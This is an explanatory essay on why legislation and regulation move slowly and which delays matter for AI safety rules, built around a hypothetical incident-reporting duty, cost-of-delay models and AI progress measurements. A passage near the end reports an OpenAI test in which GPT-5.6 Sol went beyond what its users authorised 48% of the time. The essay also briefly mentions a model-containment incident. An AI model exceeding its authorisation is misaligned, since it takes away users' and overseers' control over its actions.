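# Why lawmaking and regulation are slow, and which delays AI safety rules should keep

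## How laws and regulations are made, and why AI strains the process

Governments usually impose binding requirements on private companies in two steps. First, a legislature passes a statute that sets a goal, gives an agency the power to pursue it, and roughly defines the limits of that power. The agency then writes detailed regulations, also called rules, which are as binding on companies as the statute. Courts can examine both and set aside what they find unlawful, a process called judicial review. In the United States, the legislature is Congress, which consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate. Most agencies answer to the President, and the fifty states also make their own laws.

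At many points on this path, a single person or body can stop a proposal by refusing to move it forward. Political scientists call these veto points. Getting past them is a large part of why lawmaking takes months or years. The delay is awkward for AI laws because the systems they address may change a good deal between the first draft and enforcement.

To illustrate the stages, suppose Congress wants to regulate the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. A developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days whenever a test shows that its model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. This rule is hypothetical, but members of Congress have proposed similar ones. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the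 AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25, 2026, with the same seven-day deadline. The FRONTIER Act followed a month later. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would combine incident reporting with independent audits and a single national standard in place of differing state ones.

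### From bill to statute

Only a member of Congress can introduce the bill. It then goes to a committee, its first serious obstacle. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in detail, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains, and the committee's chair picks the few that get attention. If the chair picks this one, the committee may hold a hearing, where developers, agencies and interest groups testify. The committee then holds a markup, a session in which members vote on amendments and on whether to recommend the bill to the full chamber.

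A committee's recommendation does not guarantee a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders generally decide what reaches the floor. They can use a streamlined procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority, or have the Rules Committee write special terms for the debate. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of their own (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

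A Senate minority can filibuster the reporting duty, holding it up by threatening to talk indefinitely, because no Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions. Breaking a filibuster usually takes three-fifths of the Senate and several days. Both chambers must also agree on identical text. If the House wants reports in seven days and the Senate prefers fourteen, they trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to settle it. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber but rarely manages to, so sponsors tend to accommodate the White House early.

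If all of this doesn't happen within one two-year Congress, the sponsors must start again with a new bill. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee shortly before a new Congress was due to convene in January. Meanwhile, the issues a bill needs to cover can change. A month after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment, which means keeping models inside the systems where their developers run them. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that he was prompted by an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

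### From statute to regulation

If the bill passes, the statute will probably leave open the hard questions of which models it covers and which test results count as dangerous. Moran's bill would leave these choices to the Commerce Department. Congress delegates such decisions largely because agencies have technical expertise that it lacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). It controls the delegated power by prescribing a procedure that agencies must follow.

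Commerce drafts a proposed regulation. If the draft counts as "significant", it goes first to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks it against the President's policy preferences and collects objections from other agencies. For rules with large economic effects, OIRA also reviews an analysis of costs and benefits. A draft can end at this stage without the public ever reading it. In late February 2026, a draft rule on exports of AI chips went to OIRA, and it later vanished from the public tracking system without explanation. An unnamed official said it had never got beyond an early draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

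If OIRA clears the draft, Commerce publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments, typically for at least thirty days. Commerce must review the comments and answer the significant ones. OIRA then reviews the final version, and after publication at least another thirty days normally pass before the rule takes effect. This procedure is called notice and comment. Congress can still intervene by passing a resolution of disapproval, for which the Senate has a fast track, or by denying the agency money to enforce the rule.

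A real rule much like the imaginary one got about halfway through this process. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect safety information from developers of powerful models. The department sent out a one-off mandatory survey within three months, but its proposal for a standing duty to report did not appear in the Federal Register (2024) until September 11, more than ten months after the order, with comments due by October 11. The proposed rule would have required quarterly reports, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. The policy group ARI noted that the Biden administration left office without publishing a final version. The election was the veto point that mattered, because President Trump rescinded the underlying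 order on January 20, 2025. That also ended the demand that leading companies share safety test results, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* listed proposed rulemaking among the work that halted that day.

### In court

Suppose instead that the imaginary rule becomes final. A developer that objects can sue, and a court can strike the rule down on any of four grounds:

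- Commerce acted arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring evidence that its definition of "dangerous" made no sense.
- The rule exceeds the power that the statute granted.
- It violates a constitutional right.
- Commerce skipped a required step.

The second ground shows why it may be worth taking the time to pass a statute through Congress. The 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act rather than an AI statute. That Act lets the President gather information about the industries that support national defence, so the department had to explain at length why military suppliers might depend on AI models. ARI noted that the choice of this law "stirred some controversy". No court ever ruled on it, but a company challenging the rule would probably have started there. A statute that explicitly required the reporting would remove most of that argument.

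### Capture, haste and delay

The usual defence of all these steps is that they prevent two kinds of trouble.

Capture is the bending of a rule or a regulator towards a private interest, usually that of the regulated industry, at the public's expense. If large developers persuaded Commerce to count a result as dangerous only when the model designs an entire weapon with no human help, the reporting duty would exist on paper but hardly anyone would ever have to report. This could happen under Moran's bill, which requires Commerce to set the thresholds in consultation with AI developers and other experts. Consultation isn't itself capture, and Commerce can hardly define a dangerous result without asking the people who run the tests. Some in Congress think capture has already happened. According to Newsweek, Representative Thomas Massie alleged that technology executives write the laws that regulate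 them and pay for politicians' campaigns.

An error of haste is harm from a bad rule that more review would have caught. For example, Commerce might rush out the regulation and cover only the tests that a developer chooses to run. A company could then avoid filing reports by no longer testing for the worst capabilities, and everyone would know less than before. Outside testers would very likely have pointed out this problem during a comment period.

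The opposite failure is an error of delay, in which a good rule comes too late to prevent harm. For example, a developer learns in March that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and tells nobody. In June someone uses the model to make one, but the duty to report such a finding doesn't take effect until September.

### Delay by design and delay by accident

Some of the delay is deliberate. The comment period is meant to let outsiders find mistakes, and the requirement that two chambers agree is meant to stop a temporary majority from acting alone. The Congressional Research Service describes Senate procedure as favouring deliberation over quick action.

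Nobody designed the other delays into the process. Some bills wait because the committee has hundreds of others, and no one studies them in the meantime. An agency without enough engineers takes longer to write the same rule. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a synthesis of research that more than thirty countries and international bodies advised on. Opponents who can't win the argument also cause delay by stalling until time runs out.

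The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring ten more engineers shortens the wait without removing a check, whereas cutting the comment period from thirty days to five reduces scrutiny. But in practice the kinds of delay can be hard to tell apart. The same filibuster procedure can force a sponsor to fix a badly drafted clause or block a sound bill. When a draft disappears from OIRA review without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the review caught an error or somebody powerful disliked the rule. The law does limit delay, at least for agencies, since courts may compel an agency to take action that it has "unreasonably delayed", according to the Congressional Research Service.

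### The pacing problem

The worry that technology outruns law is known as the pacing problem, which goes back to the legal scholar Gary Marchant. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Marchant argued in 2011 that "successive waves of technical change" were arriving at an exponential rate while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. He expected that some technologies would fall under rules written for an earlier generation of products and that others would have no meaningful oversight.

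Some lag is normal and even useful. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan points out that innovation always comes before the rules for it, and reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is inordinate and unreasonable. Regulators often wait deliberately, to avoid stifling a young technology and to learn which risks are real. But Margan also describes a problem with waiting, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to control but its effects are unknown. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that control is difficult and expensive. A technology that spreads quickly leaves less time between those two points. According to Verfassungsblog, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months.

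The European Union ran into this problem while writing its main AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Then ChatGPT appeared, and in the last weeks of negotiation, in late 2023, lawmakers were fighting over how the law should cover general-purpose AI.

For AI generally, Bengio and colleagues state the mismatch this way: the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They add that a rule's yardstick can go stale even if the rule arrives on time. The 2024 reporting proposal is a case in point. It applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Developers have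 since learned to get better results by spending more computation when a model answers a question, after training is over, and a threshold based on training doesn't register that. (The Commerce Department had expected to update its technical conditions as the technology advanced, so the weakness was at least no surprise to it.)

AI differs from earlier cases in two ways that matter for lawmaking and regulation. First, developers themselves find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release miss things. Second, developers know far more than any regulator about their training data, their internal test results and the safety problems they have found, and they often have stronger models in-house than the public sees.

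Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind an "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The imaginary reporting duty is meant to give the government the evidence it lacks. But to write the rule, Commerce would need to know what dangerous test results look like, which it would learn only from the reports the rule requires.

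### Four questions to ask of any delay

Four things determine whether a delay is worth keeping, and the thirty-day public comment period on the reporting rule can illustrate them.

1. **What does anyone examine during the delay?** Here, outsiders read the draft and look for loopholes, such as the incentive to stop testing. For a bill in a committee queue the answer may be "nothing".
2. **Does evidence show that the examination works?** Agencies might change their drafts in response to good comments, or they might file the comments and proceed as planned. A step can sound protective and catch very little.
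3. **What can go wrong in the meantime?** For thirty days developers have no duty to report. That may be a small risk in a quiet month and a large one if several of them are about to release much stronger models.
4. **Could the check come after the action instead?** Commerce might issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. For a duty to send in reports this looks fairly safe, since the department can correct a bad form next quarter. It looks less safe for an order to withdraw a product, because customers who have left may not come back when the order turns out to be a mistake.

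## What delay buys and what it costs

A timing rule restricts when lawmakers may act or when their acts take effect. Examples include the thirty-day comment period and the further thirty-day wait before a final regulation applies. Some state and foreign constitutions have stricter rules. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *The Constitutional Law of Congressional Procedure*, gives two that the US Constitution lacks: a legislature must read a bill three times before enacting it, and it may not introduce or pass bills at the end of a session.

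### Why lawmakers might slow themselves down

Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that one benefit of timing rules is that they can reduce agency problems, in which people who act on others' behalf serve their own interests instead. Suppose a committee member adds a sentence to the AI reporting bill on the last night of the session, exempting a company that funds his campaigns. If the vote has to wait a week, other members, reporters and rival developers have time to find the exemption.

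Timing rules also reduce what Gersen and Posner call "deliberative pathologies", or ways that groups reason badly. Panic seems to be one. A legislature will probably write a different law two days after an AI-assisted attack than it would two months after.

Timing also affects who gains from a law. A reporting duty costs developers money from the first day, but its benefit arrives only when a report prevents an attack, perhaps long after the sponsor has left office. A legislator facing an election in November has reason to prefer laws whose benefits arrive sooner. Postponing a law's start can help it pass. Fagan points out in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* that lawmakers who would refuse a difficult reform that takes effect today may agree to it if it takes effect later.

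The benefits of delay depend on somebody using the time. Super (2021), in *Atrophying Congressional Procedures*, observes that legislators and lobbyists concentrate on the decisive step, so the easier steps get taken for granted or partly disappear. His example is the three-readings requirement. If no one expects to change a bill at its second reading, the reading adds delay without catching any problems.

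Legislatures sometimes impose deadlines, the opposite kind of timing rule. Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* argues that deadlines force reluctant agencies to act but can also produce worse decisions. If courts tend to excuse agencies on a deadline from notice and comment, an agency that dislikes public consultation may welcome a deadline.

Luppi and Parisi replied to Gersen and Posner in *Optimal Timing of Legal Intervention* (2009). Parisi and two other colleagues had already built a model in 2004 that treats passing a law like buying a machine, because the money is gone even if the purchase turns out to be useless. According to Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, lawmakers in that model wait when they can't recover the cost of lawmaking, when they expect to know more later, when the law will be worth more later, and when it would do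 little good in its first months. Even an honest, calm legislature might therefore do well to wait.

The hypothetical reporting duty meets some of these conditions better than others. Commerce would put a lot of effort into it that it couldn't recover. But if a developer already has a dangerous model, the duty might do a great deal of good in its first month. And officials will know more later only if someone collects evidence in the meantime.

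In Fagan and Khan's model, delaying a law also discourages people from preparing for it. Citizens take precautions that make the law more effective, but only if they expect it to take effect before the harm occurs. The later the effective date, the fewer precautions they take, so the best date is earlier than it would be if their behaviour were fixed, though a government that acts too early may build its sea wall in the wrong place. Similarly, a developer that expects to have to report dangerous results in three months might hire biosecurity testers now, while one that expects the duty in five years probably won't. But Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same outcome, and a developer racing its competitors may not want what lawmakers want.

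### How many people should have to agree

Much legislative delay comes from the number of people whose consent a proposal needs. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modelled the choice of that number in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider a person choosing a decision rule for a group of N people, k of whom must agree before the group acts.

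The person expects to lose something from decisions that other people make against her interests. Buchanan and Tullock call these losses external costs, E(k), and they fall as k rises. If k is 1, any resident can order the city to repair his own street at public expense. He pays only a small share of the bill, and every other resident has the same incentive, so the city spends far too much on streets. If two residents must agree, some of these repairs don't happen. If everyone must agree, E(k) is zero, because nobody would willingly accept a decision that harms them.

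Reaching agreement also takes time and effort. These decision costs, D(k), rise with k, most steeply near unanimity. When k is small and one member demands too much, the others can seek someone else's consent instead, but when everyone must consent, any member can gain by holding out.

The best k minimises E(k) + D(k). At that point, requiring one more person to agree reduces external costs by about as much as it raises decision costs. Buchanan and Tullock grant in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only D(k) mattered.

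The answer depends on what the group is deciding. When a decision could take away someone's established property rights, E(k) stays high until nearly everyone has to agree, so people will accept a slow procedure. Their example is a zoning board that may need near-consensus among the neighbours before it changes how an owner can use a plot. On this reasoning, an order to withdraw an AI model from sale should require more agreement than a duty to fill in a form.

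Fast-growing harm, however, makes the best k smaller than it would be for a stable technology. Buchanan and Tullock count the lost value of bargains that never happen as part of the decision costs, D(k). If the harm from unreported test results keeps growing, each extra month of bargaining does more damage than the month before, so D(k) climbs faster as k rises.

The model fits Congress only loosely because it treats members of the group as interchangeable, and a committee chair is not. When a chair can shelve a bill that most of Congress supports, the bill needs that one person's consent. Buchanan and Tullock expected individuals to have this sort of power mainly under rules close to unanimity. Such a veto point can raise decision costs a lot, but it is less clear that it lowers external costs much, since the chair answers to one state or district and may be protecting a private interest.

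### The option to wait

Writers who oppose early AI legislation often borrow the finance concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a similar option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. By this reasoning, a new rule's benefits have to exceed its direct costs plus the value of the lost chance to write a better rule later.

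The value of that chance depends on how hard the first rule is to undo. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that it is very hard, because businesses reorganise around a statute, some people come to make a living from compliance, and inertia keeps even a poorly designed law in place. They cite a California flammability standard for furniture that in effect became a national one and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms people understood only later. In their view, lawmakers are "far more likely to err by acting rashly" than by delaying too long.

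That is a claim about how often each error happens, so a few examples can't settle it. Critics can find bad statutes on the books, but they may have no text to criticise when a good law comes too late or never.

The argument for waiting also depends on legislators still being able to act later and learning something in the meantime. Dickinson and Frazier recommend that legislators who insist on acting pass laws that expire unless renewed. But an expiry date limits the harm a mistaken law can do, which weakens the case for waiting. Rinehart relies partly on existing law, counting more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. He also holds that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. The reporting duty is a form of detection, so his argument seems much stronger against a licensing scheme, for example, than against that duty.

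The standard reply is the Collingridge dilemma: control gets more expensive as a technology spreads, so the option loses value while regulators hold it. Companies can make this worse on purpose. Bocconi University describes a study of when regulators should step in, in which firms raise the cost of reversal, for example by integrating their platforms after a merger. Where firms can do this, the case for acting beforehand gets stronger. (One proposal, radical optionality, would have governments build up their ability to act now so that the option doesn't expire.)

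Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a political mechanism behind the dilemma. He assumes that regulators learn about a technology mostly by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But the industry also gains political power as it grows, because it has more employees and suppliers who vote, more money to donate, and perhaps a more sympathetic public. Policymakers therefore have to find the right rule before the industry can block it. Callander cites the crypto industry as a warning, because it used the high market valuations of its largest firms to fund the biggest political contributions of the 2024 US election cycle.

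A regulator can't win this race just by studying harder, because it learns from the same growth that strengthens the industry. It also can't just ask the companies. Callander reports earlier work with a co-author showing that firms hoping to profit from AI are reluctant to reveal what they know about its harms, and that competition makes this worse.

Callander suggests that Congress could hand AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry is strong. Or it could shape the industry so that political strength doesn't build up in one place, for instance by keeping the firms with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular message. The first proposal depends on the same stickiness that worries Dickinson and Frazier. Callander thinks the filibuster would protect an agency from political pressure, because opponents would need a supermajority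 to weaken it. Whether stickiness is good or bad therefore depends on whether the first version of the rule is more likely to be wrong than the version a richer industry would obtain later. Callander's essay is theoretical and doesn't estimate how fast either side of the race is moving.

### A worked example

A small model puts these considerations together. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

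Suppose the government could issue the reporting rule today, with probability p that it is a bad rule. A bad rule costs C in total, including the trouble of undoing it. Review reduces the expected cost of a mistake at a rate a per month, so after t months that cost is p·C·e^(−at). Meanwhile harm accumulates, starting at h per month and doubling every d months. Writing g for ln2/d, the total expected cost of waiting t months is:

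p·C·e^(−at) + (h/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

One more month of review is worth having as long as it saves more in expected mistakes than it allows in harm. Those two amounts are equal when a·p·C·e^(−at) = h·e^(gt). Solving for t gives the best wait:

t* = ln(a·p·C/h) / (a + ln2/d)

If the result is negative, the best wait is zero.

With p = 0.5, C = 100, a = 0.1 and h = 1, an immediate rule has an expected cost of 50, and each month of review removes about a tenth of the remaining expected cost. The table compares this case with some variations.

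| Case | Best wait, in months | Cost of acting at once | Cost at the best wait | Cost of waiting 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays constant | 16 | 50 | 26 | 26 |
| Harm doubles every 6 months | 7.5 | 50 | 36 | 56 |
| Harm doubles every 3 months | 4.9 | 50 | 40 | 180 |
| Constant harm, rule easy to undo (C = 20) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Constant harm, review teaches nothing (a = 0) | 0 | 50 | 50 | 66 |

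Some waiting is worthwhile even when harm doubles every three months. However, a procedure that suits a stable technology can be worse than no review for one whose harm grows quickly. For example, a sixteen-month wait is ideal if harm is constant, but if harm doubles every six months, it leads to more harm than issuing the rule immediately, even counting the harm from that rule's mistakes.

Because of the logarithm, higher stakes lengthen the best wait only modestly. With harm doubling every six months, doubling C from 100 to 200 adds about three months. Starting the government's review a year later, when harm has reached 4 per month, cuts the best wait from 7.5 months to about one. Commerce took most of a year just to reach its 2024 proposal.

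The model assumes that harm stops when the rule arrives, but some harm is irreversible. If someone posts a dangerous AI model's files online, no later regulation can recall the copies. The model also assumes that each month of review improves the rule, or at least doesn't damage it. But if companies lobby strategically, p may rise during the wait as the industry gains power, and review can then make the rule worse.

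It also assumes that the rule eventually passes. If a proposal has a 5% chance of dying each month, it has only a 44% chance of surviving sixteen months. The 2024 reporting proposal, for example, was never adopted.

Accounting for these omissions would mostly favor shorter waits. But in the model, even a bad rule stops the harm completely, and this simplification makes acting early look somewhat better than it is. A rule that requires the wrong reports would impose its burdens without reducing the danger.

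### How fast AI is improving

The best wait depends heavily on d, and measurements of AI progress give a rough estimate of it. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the models on the same tasks and fits a curve relating their success to the human time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the work would take a human expert; models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

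According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, which doesn't match METR's own figure for the whole period. A separate benchmark of machine-learning tasks falls between them. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the horizon grew from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. (AI models supplied the estimates of how long people would need, since the benchmark had no money to pay people.)

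If harm grew at the same speed, the best wait in the worked example would be about eight months if the doubling time were seven months, and about six months if it were four. Uncertainty about any particular model's horizon matters less here. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

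Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If this speedup cut the doubling time from four months to two, the best wait in the example would fall to 3.6 months. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

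Tests also become less useful as models improve. By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with uneven results. The models kept improving at tasks that a computer can check, but Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

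The change was even starker on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI. These scores don't give a sensible doubling time, because a score can't exceed 100%. A rule drafted in July 2025 for models scoring above 50% would have covered none at first, and fourteen months later the test would have had almost no room left to distinguish stronger models.

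AI abilities also advance at different speeds. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 points to 167.

### Capability is not harm

In the worked example, d is the doubling time of harm, and none of these tests measures harm. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. The chart's unit of difficulty also isn't constant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks was much easier for them than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

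Harm depends on more than what a model can do. Someone with access to the model must have a reason to misuse it, or the model itself must behave badly, and existing defences must fail. These conditions can become less likely as capability rises, as happened with one behaviour that OpenAI tested. It built the test after the incident involving Hugging Face, to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its users authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the more capable Astra never did.

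Harm can also grow faster than capability. If a model gets no better but ten times as many people use it, there are more chances for misuse. Some dangers may have a threshold. A model that can guide a novice through nine of the ten steps to a pathogen might cause little harm for years, and a small improvement that supplies the tenth could cause a catastrophe. The smooth doubling in the worked example doesn't fit a danger like that. The useful deadline for the rule is the date when some model can do the last step, and developers' test results are one of the few ways a government could learn that the date is close.

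## Coalition building in legislatures

To get a reporting duty in force before some AI model can supply the last step in making a pathogen, a bill's sponsors will have to win over people who would rather not have it. They first need a committee chair willing to spend time on the bill. If every seat is filled and every member votes, they then need 218 votes in the House and, to get past a filibuster, 60 in the Senate. Finally, they need the President's signature, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto.

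Anyone whose support a bill needs can ask for changes in return. Suppose two senators want the reports required by an AI safety bill kept secret, and the President wants lower fines. Secrecy might fix a real flaw, since a public account of how a model helped a novice make a pathogen would help other novices. Lower fines might only make the law cheaper to ignore. The sponsors will probably agree to both changes because they need the support.

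The last person to agree can ask for the most. In December 2009 Senate Democrats had exactly 60 votes for their health reform, and Senator Ben Nelson of Nebraska, who held out longest, obtained extra federal health money for his state alone. (It caused such an outcry that Congress took it out again a few months later.)

### The founders' defence

The classic case for making laws hard to pass comes from the *Federalist* papers, essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. *Federalist* 62, which historians usually credit to James Madison, defends the Senate by arguing that a single large assembly tends to give in to sudden passions and that members who serve briefly make blunders. If a second chamber with different members and longer terms must also agree, fewer of these mistakes become law.

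Madison was also right that constant changes to the rules of commerce benefit people with the money and time to follow them, at everyone else's expense, and deter merchants from new ventures that next year's law might forbid. In AI, Google can pay lawyers to track a reporting rule that changes every quarter, whereas a lab with twelve employees might give up.

In *Federalist* 73, Alexander Hamilton defended the President's veto by arguing that the more often people in different situations examine a measure, the less likely it is to pass because of a passion or interest they all share. He conceded that a power to stop bad laws can also stop good ones, but he thought bad laws were the greater danger.

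Hamilton assumed that leaving things as they are does little harm. That may have been reasonable for commerce in 1788, but it fails if harm doubles every few months while Congress debates. Madison's argument for stability has a similar weakness, because a law's effect can change while its wording stays the same. The training-computation threshold in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have had this problem.

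### Why veto points also block repairs

The political scientist George Tsebelis turned this intuition into a theory in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the current law. Adding a veto player can therefore never widen the range of possible changes, and may shrink it.

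Suppose the strictness of an AI law is rated from 0 (no duties) to 10 (a ban). The House wants a 6, the senators whose votes decide the matter want a 4, and the President wants a 2. Each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. If there is no existing law, which counts as 0, the President will accept anything below 4, so the sponsors might get a 3.5.

Now suppose AI becomes more dangerous and everyone wants a law one point stricter than before. The House's ideal moves to 7, the Senate's to 5 and the President's to 3. Despite this shift, the law stays at 3.5, because the President still finds it slightly too strict and the House would refuse to loosen it. The law can get stricter only when the President's ideal passes 3.5.

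Veto points also make a law hard to loosen if AI turns out safer than people feared. They protect a mistaken law as well as a good one, which matters for AI because the first federal law will very likely contain mistakes.

Tsebelis's theory doesn't imply that removing any veto point would help. In the example, the Senate sits between the House and the President, so its consent excludes nothing that the other two would accept. Abolishing the filibuster would not produce a stricter law until the President moved or enough members were ready to override him. (The theory leaves out time and effort, and a Senate that agrees with everybody can still take months to say so.)

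Tsebelis tested the theory on labour laws in Western Europe between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose coalition partners were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant labour laws. This supports the theory's prediction about the amount of change, but it doesn't show whether the laws that weren't passed would have been good.

The Affordable Care Act shows how hard it can be to fix a law after it passes. In January 2010, before the House and Senate had merged their bills, Democrats lost the sixtieth Senate seat they needed to pass a merged version, so the House passed the Senate's text almost unchanged, including a drafting error. Read literally, one clause seemed to deny insurance subsidies to people in any state that had left its insurance marketplace to the federal government. Congress could have fixed the clause with one sentence, but Democrats lacked 60 Senate votes, and Republicans,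 who soon controlled the House, wanted to repeal the whole law. The clause was still there in 2015, when the Supreme Court ruled in *King v. Burwell* that people in every state could receive the subsidies.

### Whether broad coalitions make lasting law

The evidence that bipartisan laws last, as supporters of consensus often say, is weaker than one might expect. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan tracked whether and when Congress amended major federal laws after enactment. Congress tended to amend laws sooner if they had passed under divided government, when the two parties split control of the House, Senate and presidency and laws most needed support from both.

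One likely explanation is that compromises leave both parties with something they want to change. But a quick amendment may mean either that the law was badly designed or that Congress noticed a problem and fixed it. For AI, a law that nobody ever amends would be more worrying than one amended quickly.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) suggests that whether a reform lasts depends more on what happens after enactment than on the size of the original majority. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 first passed the Senate by 97 votes to 3, but later Congresses restored many of the special tax breaks it had removed. Airline deregulation lasted, largely because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it. On this view, an AI audit requirement would last once audit firms, insurers and customers relied on it.

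It is harder to tell whether broad coalitions make *better* law. Nearly all major American statutes pass with some votes from the minority party, so researchers have few party-line statutes to compare them with. They also can't observe how failed bills would have worked.

A large majority doesn't show that lawmakers deliberated. In July 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 423 to 3, weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom revealed a huge accounting fraud. Few members wanted to explain to voters why they opposed it.

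### Laws written in a crisis

The legal scholar Roberta Romano regards Sarbanes-Oxley as a standard example of how panic produces bad law. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she compared its main corporate governance provisions with the research available at the time. For example, the Act restricted the consulting services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, but most studies had found no sign that such work made audits worse. Congress had picked up proposals that advocates had already prepared.

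Romano later generalised this in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argues that financial legislation arrives after a crash, when legislators know least about what went wrong and feel the most pressure to act. The veto points then make whatever they enacted hard to change. She proposes a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it, along with a mandatory review and more freedom for regulators to grant exemptions.

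John Coffee argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a crisis is often the only time when a law like Dodd-Frank can pass. Banks are few, rich and permanently interested in banking law. Millions of people would lose from a banking collapse, but each has little reason to spend time on the law. After a crash they pay attention for a while, and politicians can gain by representing them. Once the public loses interest, the industry works quietly to weaken the law. If the law had an expiry date, the public would have to win again in a calm year, when it isn't paying attention.

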